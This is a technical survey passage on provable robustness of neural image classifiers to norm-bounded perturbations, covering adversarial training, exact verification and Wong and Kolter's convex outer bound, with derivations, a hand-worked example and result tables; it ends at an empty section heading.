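# Provable robustness to norm-bounded perturbations: training deep networks against convex outer bounds

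## Adversarial examples and the case for proofs, up to 2017

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. A classifier is provably robust at an input if a proof, called a certificate, shows that no change up to a stated size alters its prediction there. Ordinary training rarely produces a network that anyone can certify. Certified training aims to produce one by replacing the usual loss with a computable upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed change could cause, and minimising that bound. The first such methods appeared in 2017. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) introduced one of them, a convex outer bound that extended certified training from networks with one hidden layer to deep ones. Most of the early work used two small image datasets, the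 handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour images of CIFAR-10, each with ten classes.

### Classifiers, norm balls and adversarial examples

A neural classifier maps an input $x$ to one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and usually applies the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, to every entry. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. Verification is hard mainly because these states can change as the input changes.

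An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that is close to a natural input $x$ but that the network misclassifies. Work on images mostly measures closeness with the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The allowed inputs then form a ball (geometrically a cube) in which all pixels may change at once, each by up to the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.1 on MNIST is a tenth of the way from black to white. The l2 norm instead measures the Euclidean length of the change. Both norms are convenient proxies, and neither captures what people can see.

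Undefended networks do very badly by this measure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% when they moved every pixel by 0.3 in whichever direction raised the loss.

### Training against an attack

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of robust training as a problem with two levels:

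$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the worst loss in the ball, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum cheaply, so adversarial training substitutes an attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient, moves back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats:

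$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

The network then trains on the perturbed image as if it were the original. Danskin's theorem from optimisation justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum, because a step against the gradient at that maximum also reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but in practice the training loss fell steadily.

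The resulting networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 under the strongest attacks the group tried. These are empirical robust accuracies, which depend on how thoroughly the attack searches. The MNIST network scored 93.2% against 40 PGD steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. PGD returns a point in the ball, so the loss it finds is at most the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that PGD was close to the best a gradient-based attack could do, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

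### Why a failed attack proved little

By 2017 researchers had good reason to distrust defences that had only survived existing attacks. A stronger attack had already broken defensive distillation, an early and well-known defence. The most systematic account, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), appeared early the next year. It examined nine uncertified defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient that attacks follow, which stopped the usual attacks from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them.

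Attackers could often get around this easily. A typical defence puts a non-differentiable clean-up step, such as a denoiser, in front of the classifier. The attacker runs that step normally on the forward pass and treats it as the identity function on the backward pass, which works because a clean-up step changes its input very little. Against defences that rely on randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the last. They also pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

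Adversarial training with PGD kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in the same study, so the failure of the other defences is not evidence against it. A subtler problem is that PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small, seemingly robust network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points at radius 0.1. Exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network labelled a two.

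### Exact verification and its cost

Exhaustive search is possible because, for a trained network, everything in the problem is linear except the ReLUs. The task is to decide whether the ball contains any point at which a wrong logit exceeds the right one. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of tool from software verification, can try a state for each ReLU, pass the remaining linear problem to a standard algorithm, and backtrack if that fails. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations to try, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as one reason the plain approach does not scale.

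In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver that temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies as it searches, and splits into two cases only when a particular ReLU has needed repair five times. They tested it on prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of the rest. Solving time still grew steeply with the radius. At one test input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1.

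Integer programming is the other exact route. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the input $z$ of each ReLU over the whole ball. If $u \le 0$ the output is always zero, and if $l \ge 0$ it always equals $z$, so neither case needs a guess. A ReLU with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable, and it gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

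$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a)$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces the output $y$ to zero, and $a = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns this exact description into the convex relaxation used for the convex outer bound. Verification time depends far more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. On an average image, the network with certified training had 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the one with adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds.

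No cleverness in the solver removes the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. One ReLU is enough for a clause. If $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

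is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up these outputs over all clauses, and the sum can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A method that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time too, and P would equal NP.

A finished network of moderate size can be checked even though the problem is NP-complete. Tjeng and colleagues verified the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images in about 10 hours on eight processors. Checking during training takes much longer because the weights change at every step, and each image in the batch then needs a new search. One pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take nearly 60 hours at 3.5 seconds an image, or three months at 136 seconds, and training needs many passes.

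### Four accuracies in a fixed order

Attacks, exact solvers and certificates give different figures for the same network, and the figures always fall in the same order:

$$\text{clean} \;\ge\; \text{empirical robust} \;\ge\; \text{true robust} \;\ge\; \text{certified}$$

Clean accuracy is the highest because the ball includes the unperturbed image, so a network that misclassifies that image also fails the robustness test on that input. Empirical robust accuracy is at least the true robust accuracy, since an attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a method certifies, is at most the true robust accuracy if the method is sound, meaning that every input it certifies is robust. A sound method may fail to certify an input that is robust. Papers of the period reported error rates,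 which reverse the order, so clean error is the smallest and certified error the largest.

Tjeng and colleagues could measure all four because their solver gave a definite answer for every test image on several networks. The rows below are for one small convolutional design, which they verified on MNIST after certified training at four radii. The certified column uses Wong and Kolter's bound, and the published error rates are in brackets.

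| Radius | Clean | Under PGD | True robust (exact) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% (1.89%) | 95.89% (4.11%) | 95.62% (4.38%) | 94.18% (5.82%) |
| 0.2 | 95.77% (4.23%) | 90.46% (9.54%) | 89.32% (10.68%) | 82.50% (17.50%) |
| 0.3 | 88.60% (11.40%) | 77.30% (22.70%) | 74.21% (25.79%) | 64.97% (35.03%) |
| 0.4 | 73.87% (26.13%) | 60.78% (39.22%) | 51.02% (48.98%) | 37.51% (62.49%) |

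At radius 0.1, PGD overstates robustness by only about a quarter of a percentage point. At 0.4, PGD overstates it by almost ten points, and the certificate understates it by more than thirteen. The order holds only within a row, so a network with low certified accuracy may be more robust than one with high certified accuracy, and merely harder to certify.

### The first certified training

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argued in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that it is better to minimise an upper bound. Minimising a lower bound moves the network towards parameters where the bound is loose, because the loss looks lower there than it is. A loose upper bound makes the loss look higher than it is, so minimising it tends to move the network away from such parameters.

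Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a guarantee for individual inputs that needs no search through the states of the hidden units. Suppose a differentiable classifier with logits $f_j$ predicts class $c$ at $x$. Write $m_j = f_c - f_j$ for the lead of class $c$ over class $j$, and $G_j(R)$ for the largest $q$-norm that the gradient of $m_j$ reaches within distance $R$ of $x$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Then the prediction cannot change for any $\delta$ with

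$$\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \min\Big\{ R,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{m_j(x)}{G_j(R)} \Big\}$$

The fraction is the lead at $x$ divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink nearby. The inequality holds for every positive $R$, so the best certificate comes from the $R$ that maximizes the right-hand side. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a computable bound on the denominator for the l2 norm and networks with one hidden layer. Because this bound covers only the neighbourhood of $x$, it certified radii up to eight times larger than those from a bound on the gradient over all inputs. The amount of computation rises rapidly with more layers, since almost every path through the network needs separate treatment.

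Their training penalised a proxy for this bound, the squared difference between the class gradients at the training points. The certificates computed afterwards are sound either way, but the penalty does not directly constrain gradients elsewhere in the ball. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that several earlier defences had flattened the loss only at the training points and left it sharply curved right beside them.

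Their own method trains on the bound itself, in the l-infinity norm. Take two classes and let $f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx)$ be the wrong logit minus the right one, with $W$ the first layer's weights, $\sigma$ the ReLU and $v$ the difference between the two classes' output weights. Within the ball, $f$ can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest l1 norm of its gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). That gradient is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, where $s$ lists the slope of each hidden unit. The first relaxation lets every slope take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some image in the ball produces that combination. What remains is a quadratic problem much like MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem on graphs, for which Goemans and Williamson had found a good convex relaxation in 1995. The same device gives

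$$f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\, S, \qquad S = \max_{P}\, \mathrm{tr}(MP)$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix built from the weights and $P$ ranges over the positive semidefinite matrices with no diagonal entry above 1. The term $S$ does not involve $x$, so one semidefinite program per pair of classes covers every image. The price is that the bound cannot take advantage of ReLUs that happen to be stable around a particular image.

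Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be too slow. By duality, though, any vector $c$ gives a valid upper bound on $S$:

$$D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \mathbf{1}^\top \max(c, 0)$$

Here $D$ is the number of rows of $M$, and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Training adjusts $c$ together with the weights, which requires computing one leading eigenvector per pair of classes. A valid certificate is available at every step.

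On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network with 500 hidden units reached 95.8% clean accuracy, 84% accuracy under PGD and 65% certified accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed most of the gap from Mądry's results to the network's shallowness, since adversarial training of the same small design reached only 89% under PGD. That does not explain the 19-point gap between PGD and certified accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues later closed part of this gap with their exact solver, which raised certified accuracy to 69.19% but ran out of time on many of the remaining images. The semidefinite bound was informative because the network had been trained against it. On networks trained in other ways, the bound was close to useless, even when they withstood PGD.

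The derivation needs a gradient that contains only one layer of activation slopes, so the method applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later gave a different relaxation that certifies ReLU networks of any depth, including networks trained without regard to it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that for a least-squares version of the attack problem, this newer certificate is exact with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually conservative with several. Both results concern certifying networks that are already trained, and in 2017 the semidefinite approach offered no way to train a deep network.

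## Training against a convex outer bound: Wong and Kolter, 2017

In November 2017, days after Raghunathan and colleagues released their semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer, Wong and Kolter posted a method for ReLU networks of any depth. Both methods train on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, but Wong and Kolter's bounds the set of outputs the network can produce, while the semidefinite method bounds the gradient.

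Write the network as

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(0, \hat z_i)$$

where $z_1 = x$ is the image, the hat marks a value before the ReLU, and $\hat z_k$ holds the logits. As the perturbed image moves through the ball, the logits trace out a set:

$$\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Wong and Kolter call this set the adversarial polytope. The ball is convex and linear layers preserve convexity, but ReLUs may not, so the polytope is usually not convex. Let $c$ be the vector with 1 at the correct class, −1 at one wrong class and 0 elsewhere. Then $c^\top \hat z_k$ is the margin between the two classes, and the network is robust at $x$ if the smallest margin over the polytope is positive for every wrong class.

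Finding that minimum exactly requires solving the integer program, which is too slow for training. Instead, we can enclose the set in a larger convex set and minimise over that. A positive minimum over the larger set proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because it may occur at a point that no image in the ball produces.

### Relaxing the unstable ReLUs

Suppose the input $\hat z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$ for every image in the ball. If the ReLU is stable, its output is a linear function of $\hat z$ and needs no relaxation. If it is unstable, three inequalities replace it:

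$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}$$

The triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$ is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$.

The triangle is tallest at $\hat z = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to $-ul/(u-l)$. This maximum is 1 for an input range from −2 to 2, but less than 0.1 for a range from −0.1 to 2. So an unstable ReLU loosens the bound only slightly if its input range barely crosses zero, and much more if the range extends far on both sides.

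Wong and Kolter acknowledged that Ehlers had used the triangle earlier in 2017 to speed up an exact solver; their contribution was to use it to train networks.

With every unstable ReLU relaxed, minimising the margin becomes a linear program. It can be solved in polynomial time, but it has at least as many variables as the network has hidden units, and training would require solving one for every image and every wrong class at every step.

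### The dual network

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose variables are multipliers on the constraints of the first. Any feasible multipliers give a value no higher than the minimum of the original program, and the best ones give exactly that minimum. Training can therefore use any feasible multipliers, even if they are not optimal, and still have a valid lower bound on the margin.

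A single backward pass through the network finds a lower bound on the margin. The pass starts from $\nu_k = -c$ and computes $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ at each linear layer. The entry $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ is the rate at which the bound falls as the output of unit $j$ in layer $i$ rises. At each ReLU, the pass must replace the unit's output with a linear function of its input that cannot increase the margin. This function is zero or the input itself for a stable unit, and depends on the sign of $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ for an unstable unit.

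If $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ is positive, a larger output reduces the margin, so the worst case lies on the upper edge of the triangle. That edge has slope $u/(u-l)$ and does not pass through the origin, which adds a fixed cost. If $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ is negative, a smaller output reduces the margin and the worst case lies on one of the two lower edges. Any line $z = \alpha \hat z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays on or below both, so any such $\alpha$ is allowed and costs nothing extra. Together:

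$$\nu_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{always inactive} \\ \hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{always active} \\ \frac{u_{i,j}}{u_{i,j}-l_{i,j}}\,[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_+ - \alpha_{i,j}\,[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_- & \text{unstable} \end{cases}$$

Here $[a]_+ = \max(a,0)$ and $[a]_- = \max(-a,0)$. Apart from the last case, this is ordinary backpropagation, which is why Wong and Kolter describe the dual problem as a network.

An optimiser could search for the best $\alpha$ at each unit, but Wong and Kolter usually fixed it at $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the upper edge. Positive and negative values in the backward pass are then scaled by the same factor, so each ReLU layer multiplies by a diagonal matrix $D_i$ with entries 0, 1 or $u/(u-l)$. This makes the whole backward pass linear in $c$. The resulting bounds are somewhat looser, but the bounds on hidden units become practical to compute.

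The resulting lower bound on the margin is

$$J_\epsilon(x,\nu) = -\sum_{i} b_i^\top \nu_{i+1} \;-\; \hat\nu_1^\top x \;-\; \epsilon \|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i,\,j \in \mathcal{I}_i} l_{i,j}\,[\nu_{i,j}]_+$$

where $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the set of unstable ReLUs in layer $i$. The first two terms are the margin at the unperturbed image, computed as if each unstable ReLU were a line through the origin with slope $u/(u-l)$. The third is the most that a change of $\epsilon$ per pixel can take off a linear function: every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. (For perturbations measured in another norm, the dual norm takes the place of the l1 norm.) The last term is the fixed cost of the upper edges. It is never positive, since $l$ is negative at an unstable unit. If there are no unstable units, the network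 is linear over the whole ball and $J$ is the exact worst margin.

### Bounds on the hidden units

All of this assumes that $l$ and $u$ are known for every hidden unit. The same bound supplies them, one layer at a time. For the first hidden layer they follow directly from the weights:

$$l_2 = W_1 x + b_1 - \epsilon \|W_1\|_1, \qquad u_2 = W_1 x + b_1 + \epsilon \|W_1\|_1$$

with the norm taken separately over each row of $W_1$. These limits are exact. They determine which ReLUs in that layer are unstable and what slope each gets. That is enough to treat each unit of the next layer as if it were an output of a smaller network and to bound it with $J$, and so on up to the logits.

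Each unit needs a lower and an upper limit, but linearity means that one backward pass gives both. Start it from $+1$ at the unit in question, and let $\psi = x^\top \hat\nu_1 + \sum_i b_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ be the value it assigns to the unperturbed image. Then

$$l = \psi - \epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 + \sum_{i,\,j \in \mathcal{I}_i} l_{i,j}[-\nu_{i,j}]_+, \qquad u = \psi + \epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 - \sum_{i,\,j \in \mathcal{I}_i} l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+$$

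where the sums run over earlier layers only. Errors build up along the way, because loose limits in one layer widen the triangles there, which loosens the limits in the next.

A simpler method passes a separate interval for each unit from layer to layer and ignores how the units depend on one another. Wong and Kolter tried this on a random network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. At a small radius, the true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85. The convex outer bound came close to that, while the layerwise intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47. Wong and Kolter called such bounds "essentially vacuous", though the network they tested was untrained.

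### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (0,0)$, and the perturbation radius is 1. Two hidden units have inputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and their outputs after the ReLU are $z_1$ and $z_2$ (the subscripts now number units instead of layers). There are two classes, and the margin in favour of the correct one is $3.5 - z_1 - z_2$.

If both units are active, $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, which is also at most 2. So the true worst-case margin is 1.5, and the network is robust.

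For the bound, both hidden inputs range from −2 to 2, so both units are unstable with slope $2/(2+2) = 1/2$. The backward pass starts at −1. The output weights are −1 and −1, which gives $\hat\nu = (1, 1)$ at the hidden layer, and the slope halves this to $\nu = (1/2, 1/2)$. The first layer's weights then give $(1/2 + 1/2,\; 1/2 - 1/2) = (1, 0)$ at the pixels. The only nonzero bias is 3.5 and the image is zero, so

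$$J = 3.5 - 0 - 1 \cdot (1 + 0) + (-2)\cdot\tfrac12 + (-2)\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.5$$

This is positive, so the bound certifies the input. (Plain intervals would let each output reach 2 independently, and their bound of −0.5 would certify nothing.)

The bound is 1 below the true worst margin, and the relaxation accounts for the whole gap. The upper edges allow $z_1 \le (x_1+x_2)/2 + 1$ and $z_2 \le (x_1-x_2)/2 + 1$, which add up to $x_1 + 2$, or 3 at most. At the image $(1,0)$, for example, the two units each output 1, but the relaxation allows 1.5 for both. The linear program's minimum is also 0.5, so solving it exactly would give no better bound than the single backward pass. For a general radius $\epsilon$, the same calculation gives a bound of $3.5 - 3\epsilon$, while the true worst margin is $3.5 - 2\epsilon$. The network is robust up to a radius of 1.75, but the bound proves this only up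 to about 1.17.

### From margins to a training loss

Training needs a loss, and with more than two classes there are several margins to combine. Let $J_\epsilon(x)$ now be the vector whose entry for each wrong class is the lower bound on the margin over that class, with 0 for the correct class $y$. Wong and Kolter proved that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; L\big(-J_\epsilon(x),\, y\big)$$

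The loss $L$ has to meet two conditions, both of which cross-entropy satisfies. Adding the same constant to every logit must leave it unchanged, and raising a wrong logit must never lower it. By the first condition we can subtract the correct logit from all of them, so that each wrong entry becomes minus a margin. By the second, replacing each of these entries with its largest possible value can only increase the loss, and $-J_\epsilon(x)$ is at least that large. For cross-entropy the right-hand side is

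$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-J_{\epsilon,j}(x)}\Big)$$

In the small network above, this comes to 0.47, while the true worst-case loss is 0.20 and the loss at the unperturbed image is 0.03. With more classes, the bound can be looser still, because it uses a separate worst perturbation for each wrong class even if no single image is the worst case for all of them.

One training step computes the limits $l$ and $u$ layer by layer, runs the dual network for every wrong class, puts the results into the cross-entropy and updates the weights by gradient descent. The gradient also flows through the computation of the limits, so training can reduce the loss by making hidden units stable. Training does not use a linear programming solver.

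If every entry for a wrong class is positive, the image is certified. Locus Lab (2019), Kolter's research group, pointed out in a tutorial on the method that there is then no need to test the image with heuristic attacks. Each certificate covers only one image. A low training loss guarantees nothing about new images, so measuring certified accuracy on a test set requires computing the bound for each test image.

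### Results on four datasets

The first test was a toy problem with 50 randomly labelled points in a square, each at least 0.08 from the others. Wong and Kolter wanted a network whose prediction was constant within 0.03 of every point. Standard training classified the points correctly but left some with a different predicted label nearby. Training on the bound brought the certified error to zero. A solution had to exist because the balls of radius 0.03 around the points do not overlap, but the experiment showed that gradient descent could find one that the bound could verify.

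For MNIST, Wong and Kolter used a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers, a layer of 100 units and the ten logits. The convolutional layers have 16 and 32 filters of size 4×4 with stride 2, and the network has 4,804 ReLUs in total. They trained it for 100 passes through the data with batches of 50 images. Training at radius 0.1 failed to converge from some random starting weights, which they fixed by starting the radius at 0.05 and raising it steadily over the first 50 passes.

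The whole run took about five hours on one GPU, or three minutes per pass. Exact verification on CPUs would have taken more than two days.

The other datasets were Fashion-MNIST, Human Activity Recognition (HAR) and SVHN. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, HAR has smartphone sensor readings labelled by activity, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. The HAR network has only one hidden layer. Published error rates are in brackets.

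| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 98.93% (1.07%) | 18.32% (81.68%) | 0% (100%) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 98.20% (1.80%) | 95.89% (4.11%) | 94.18% (5.82%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 90.64% (9.36%) | 18.15% (81.85%) | 0% (100%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 78.27% (21.73%) | 68.37% (31.63%) | 65.47% (34.53%) |
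| HAR, 0.05 | standard | 95.05% (4.95%) | 36.18% (63.82%) | 18.44% (81.56%) |
| HAR, 0.05 | certified | 92.20% (7.80%) | 78.48% (21.52%) | 78.10% (21.90%) |
| SVHN, 0.01 | standard | 83.99% (16.01%) | 16.57% (83.43%) | 0% (100%) |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 79.62% (20.38%) | 66.26% (33.74%) | 59.33% (40.67%) |

The paper gives two figures for certified error on SVHN, 40.67% in its table and 42.09% in its text. The second would make the certified accuracy 57.91%. The MNIST result also changed after the first version of the paper, from November 2017, which reported a certified accuracy of 91.6% (8.4% certified error) on the same task.

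The MNIST figure of 94.18% was far above the 65% that Raghunathan and colleagues had certified at the same radius. At this small radius and on this easy dataset, the certified network also seems to have been about as robust as an adversarially trained one, and it was much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues adversarially trained a network of the same design and measured 95.90% accuracy under PGD, practically the same as the certified network. Using their solver, they found that the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy was at most 95.79%, against 95.62% for the certified network. The adversarially trained network had somewhat higher clean accuracy, at 99.04%.

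The results on Fashion-MNIST are less encouraging, because certified training lowered clean accuracy by more than 12 points. The certificate is within 3 points of the PGD result, so most of the shortfall comes from the trained network, and a tighter certificate for that network would recover little. These experiments cannot show whether a tighter bound during training would have produced a better network. On SVHN, the radius is a tenth of the MNIST radius, and even standard training reached only 84% accuracy, which suggests that the network was too small for the task.

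### How tight the bound is

The bound can lose accuracy in two places. The relaxation may allow outputs that no image produces, and the backward pass, with its fixed $\alpha$, may give a value below the linear program's minimum. Wong and Kolter measured the second error by solving the linear program exactly for their MNIST network. The gap was very small after certified training and much larger with random weights or after standard training.

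The trained weights help explain why. The term $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ acts like an l1 penalty, which tends to push weights to zero, and the convolutional filters were highly sparse, with some entirely zero. Few ReLUs were unstable in any layer. On an average image, more than half of the ReLUs in the first layer and about 90% of those in the third were always inactive. Such a network is nearly linear for Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver, which reached an answer on more than 95% of the test images without splitting any ReLU into cases.

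This stability is specific to the radius used in training. When Tjeng and colleagues gradually increased the radius for the network trained at 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply just past 0.102. The two comparison networks, trained by other methods, showed no such abrupt change. Certified training had apparently made the units only just stable enough for the training radius.

Certificates of this kind are weak on networks trained without the bound. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks with standard training and two or three hidden layers of 20 units. The best certified distance from several relaxation methods, including the linear program with this relaxation, was less than half the true distance in the l-infinity norm, and the gap grew with depth. The 0% certified accuracy for standard networks in the table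 is weaker evidence of a loose bound than it looks, because on MNIST the PGD attack failed on only 18% of the images, so at most 18% could have been certified.

Even after certified training, the bound is looser at large radii. On the small MNIST design, the gap between certified and true robust accuracy was more than nine times as large at radius 0.4 as at 0.1. The average number of unstable ReLUs rose only from 121 to 173, so their number alone probably doesn't explain the larger gap. Wider input ranges also make each triangle taller. A small part of the gap arises because the linear program lets pixels leave the range from 0 to 1, whereas the exact solver considers only valid images.

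The gap between certified and true robust accuracy grows with network size. For a network with ten times as many ReLUs, trained at radius 0.3 in the same group's 2018 work, the bound certified an accuracy of 58.02%. Tjeng and colleagues showed that the true robust accuracy was between 75.81% and 75.88%. At the same radius, the small design had slightly lower true robust accuracy, 74.21%, but higher certified accuracy, 64.97%.

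On HAR, by contrast, the certified error was within 0.4 points of the error under PGD, and Wong and Kolter found that the two stayed close when they trained at larger radii. The HAR network has only one hidden layer, so the limits $l$ and $u$ are exact and there are no later layers in which errors can accumulate. This fits the other evidence that depth is a large part of the difficulty.

### Flagging suspicious inputs

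Computing certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which are unknown when the network is in use. The input may also have been tampered with already. Wong and Kolter proposed using the bound as a detector for such inputs. The detector treats the class that the network predicts for the incoming image $x'$ as the label and computes the margin bounds. If all of them are positive, the prediction is the same everywhere within $\epsilon$ of $x'$. If $x'$ is a perturbed copy of some original image, that original also lies within $\epsilon$, so the perturbation has not changed the prediction. If any bound is negative, the detector flags the input.

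The detector never misses an adversarial example within the radius, but it raises false alarms. It would flag at most 5.82% of unperturbed test images on MNIST and at most about 41% on SVHN, because it passes every image that counts towards certified accuracy. It also passes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, as long as the wrong prediction is stable.

An attacker can cause more false alarms than these figures suggest. If the original image is certified at radius $\epsilon$, no allowed perturbation changes its prediction. But the detector accepts the perturbed copy only if it is certified too, and the ball around the copy extends up to $2\epsilon$ from the original. An attacker can therefore sometimes get an image rejected even though its prediction hasn't changed, which may matter in a system where rejections are disruptive.

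### Why the cost is quadratic

Wong and Kolter aimed to keep the computation needed for training within a couple of orders of magnitude of ordinary training. They acknowledged that the method would not scale to networks of the size used for ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs. Two terms in the bound cause this limitation.

The first is $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$. The bias terms are cheap, because they are linear and a single vector sent through the layers gives their contribution to every unit at once. A sum of absolute values offers no such shortcut, since each entry has to be known before its sign can be dropped. The algorithm has to build the full matrix

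$$W_1^\top D_2 W_2^\top D_3 W_3^\top \cdots$$

which amounts to sending an identity matrix through the network, with one row for every input pixel. The diagonal matrices $D_i$ depend on the image, so almost none of this work can be shared across a batch.

The second is the sum over unstable ReLUs, which contains $[\nu_{i,j}]_+$. This term is nonlinear for the same reason, so each unstable ReLU needs its own pass from its layer to the end of the network. Stable ReLUs contribute nothing to the sum, so they need no pass.

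An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Tjeng and colleagues counted about 120 unstable ReLUs per image in the trained network. Their count is on the low side because they used tighter limits. That makes about 900 vectors per image and 45,000 for a batch of 50, compared with 50 in ordinary training. The number is probably higher early in training, before the loss has made units stable.

Larger networks have more vectors to propagate, and each vector takes more computation. If a fixed share of the ReLUs is unstable, doubling the number of hidden units doubles both the number of vectors and the computation per vector, so the computation for the second term quadruples. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) said this quadratic worst case made the approach impractical for larger networks, and they replaced both exact sums with estimates from random projections.

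## Extending the bound to residual connections and other nonlinearities, 2018

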